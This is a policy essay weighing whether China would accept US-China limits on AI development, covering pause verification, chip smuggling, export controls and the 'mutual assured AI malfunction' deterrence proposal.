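China may also have more to bargain with. For most of the unofficial nuclear talks, its arsenal was so small that Washington had little reason to make concessions in return for a limit on it. In AI, the United States would need China's agreement to slow down for long. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as American companies lead those linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Epoch's average estimate of that lead would allow a pause of about seven months.

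The two countries also face similar dangers at nearly the same time. If an American model can break into hospital networks today, an open Chinese model may be able to do so within a year, and anyone could then use it against either country. UK AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it or reliably restore its safeguards. Chinese hospitals would be at risk too, so a rule on testing models for such abilities before release would benefit China even if the United States stayed ahead.

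These arguments assume that Washington would settle for a lead of some particular size. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher at the institute GovAI describes asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies that it was "the larger, the better". She thinks exaggerated reports of Chinese progress sustain the fear of losing even when tests show China is behind. If she is right, Beijing has no reason to expect American demands to ease at any particular gap. Americans had much the same complaint about China's "lean and effective" nuclear force, because China never said how many weapons that meant.

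### Reasons for China to refuse them

A small gap also makes cheating more worthwhile. Suppose both countries agree to stop developing better models and China secretly continues at its normal speed. If it started seven months behind, it would draw level in seven months, so American inspectors would have that long to catch it. A two-month lag would leave them only two months. China would need about thirty years to match the American warhead stockpile, even if it kept adding warheads at its 2020 to 2024 pace.

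A pause would leave China even less protected against cheating than the United States, because China would start from behind. If American companies cheated for six months, their lead would grow from seven months to thirteen, and China might not find out until they released something. A Chinese official could reasonably think that continuing to race was safer than trusting a pause.

Limits on AI would also do China more economic harm than limits on nuclear weapons. Warheads bring in no revenue, and China lost very little when it gave up peaceful nuclear explosions for the test ban. But the same AI model may both find flaws in an enemy's software and write code for a bank. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI, and by July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion. A ceiling on general capability would hold back all such companies. Banning a dangerous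 use would cost them far less, which is another argument for starting with bans.

Verification would be difficult, especially for limits on how data centres are used. A data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile silo. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

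The total number of chips is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the total must include both the chips in China and those that Chinese companies can access abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Holding the rest constant, China could have had anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million. That range is proportionally wider than the 460 to 620 estimated for its warheads, and an American negotiator trying to freeze China's total would not know it to within a million chips.

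Chip smuggling also gives Beijing a reason for secrecy that it did not have in the nuclear talks. An honest declaration of its computing power would have to include chips that reached China in breach of American law, and Washington could use the declaration to find the suppliers.

AI capability is easier to check than nuclear weapons in one respect. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without China's permission, while no American inspector ever had such access to a Chinese warhead. But this openness was a commercial choice, and Chinese companies could end it by keeping their best models private. An agreement would also have to cover models that exist only inside a laboratory. A developer can copy such a model in hours, so inspectors who had seen one copy destroyed could not be sure there was no other.

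### Export controls

Washington restricts the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them. IFP, an American think tank that supports the controls, openly calls restrictions on powerful chips the best way to "maximize the United States’ AI compute advantage in the short term". This aim is very close to the "unilateral absolute advantage" that Wang Yi objected to. American officials could say that missile defence was aimed at North Korea, but they cannot make a similar claim about the chip controls, which are meant for China.

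A freeze on computing power would look worse to Beijing while US export controls remained in place, because China would be agreeing to a shortage that Washington had created and that China hoped to overcome. Chinese negotiators would almost certainly ask for the controls to end first.

That would be a large concession. CFR estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. This problem also divides the people who most want an agreement to slow down. Amodei wants to keep the American lead as large as possible so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. But the measures that would protect that lead are the most likely to persuade Beijing that a slowdown is a trick. Washington cannot withhold chips to gain time for a pause of its own and also offer the same chips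 in exchange for a joint pause.

The controls seem to have kept China short of computing power without yet pushing its models far behind. China depends on smuggled and rented chips, and Z.ai delayed releases for lack of chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks recent Chinese gains raise doubts about the controls' usefulness. If China is short of chips but still competitive, Beijing has a strong grievance and a reasonable chance of keeping up, which gives it little reason to make concessions.

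### Deterrence between AI powers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States and China could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI system strong enough to dominate it. A government that saw such a project coming could steal its secrets, sabotage it with a cyberattack or, in the end, bomb its data centres. Each government would know that its own bid for dominance would probably fail, so neither would try. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it already described relations between the major powers.

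Near-parity makes the proposal more plausible, because a country only months behind may understand what its rival is building and can threaten to stop it. The proposal also relies on the fact that training the largest models takes huge sites, which use as much power as a city and are difficult to hide or defend.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, however, because under this scheme a government would have to attack first, in peacetime, on a guess about what a rival's research might lead to. Nobody has defined when a project becomes a bid for dominance, so a government might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait for proof and act too late. Copies of the model kept elsewhere would also survive the destruction of a data centre. The victim would then have good reason to disperse and hide its computing power, which would make the next project harder to detect.

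If the two countries sabotaged each other's AI projects, the conflict might not stay limited to AI. If American software got into a Chinese data centre that the armed forces also used, Chinese officers might not know whether Washington was targeting an AI model or their command system. This is another form of entanglement, and there is even less experience of handling it.

Beijing's likely response has to be inferred from its positions on related subjects. The idea is somewhat attractive for a country with less computing power, because it would let China stop an American breakthrough that it could not match. Chinese experts wanted much the same from mutual vulnerability. But Xi has signed a statement with Putin that puts preventing crises ahead of "managing" confrontation, and he could hardly endorse a system of threatened attacks on Chinese territory. A Chinese analyst might also notice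 that China has fewer large sites to lose. If the United States could disable most of them at once and keep most of its own, it would have something like a first-strike capability, and the arrangement would reproduce the insecurity that China has complained of for decades.

### What Beijing might do

If near-parity is making limits more attractive, China will probably start to propose specific ones. So far it has preferred general principles, which commit it to little. An offer to declare its largest data centres, or to let a joint team test a strong model before its release, would be much better evidence of interest in limits, especially if Beijing made it while the chip controls were still in force. It would also be some evidence if the government held back a Chinese model because of what it could do, at some cost to the company that built it.

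The timing of such offers would also help show Beijing's motives. If the lag in models does grow to nine months and Beijing then loses interest in the AI dialogue, that would fit the argument from weakness. If Beijing instead became keener on a ceiling as it fell behind, it would more likely be trying to make the Americans wait, as Trump suspects.

The case against would look stronger if China refused even to discuss accidents until Washington relaxed its chip controls, or suspended the dialogue after new controls. It would also look stronger if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models and the state began hiding new data centres. Some of this would be hard to interpret, since a company may keep a model private to make money from it. A Chinese proposal for an equal ceiling would also be ambiguous, because China would gain from it whether or not it was worried about the technology.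 If China accepted a ban on something its companies do well, and let Americans verify it, that would be much harder to explain as a tactic.
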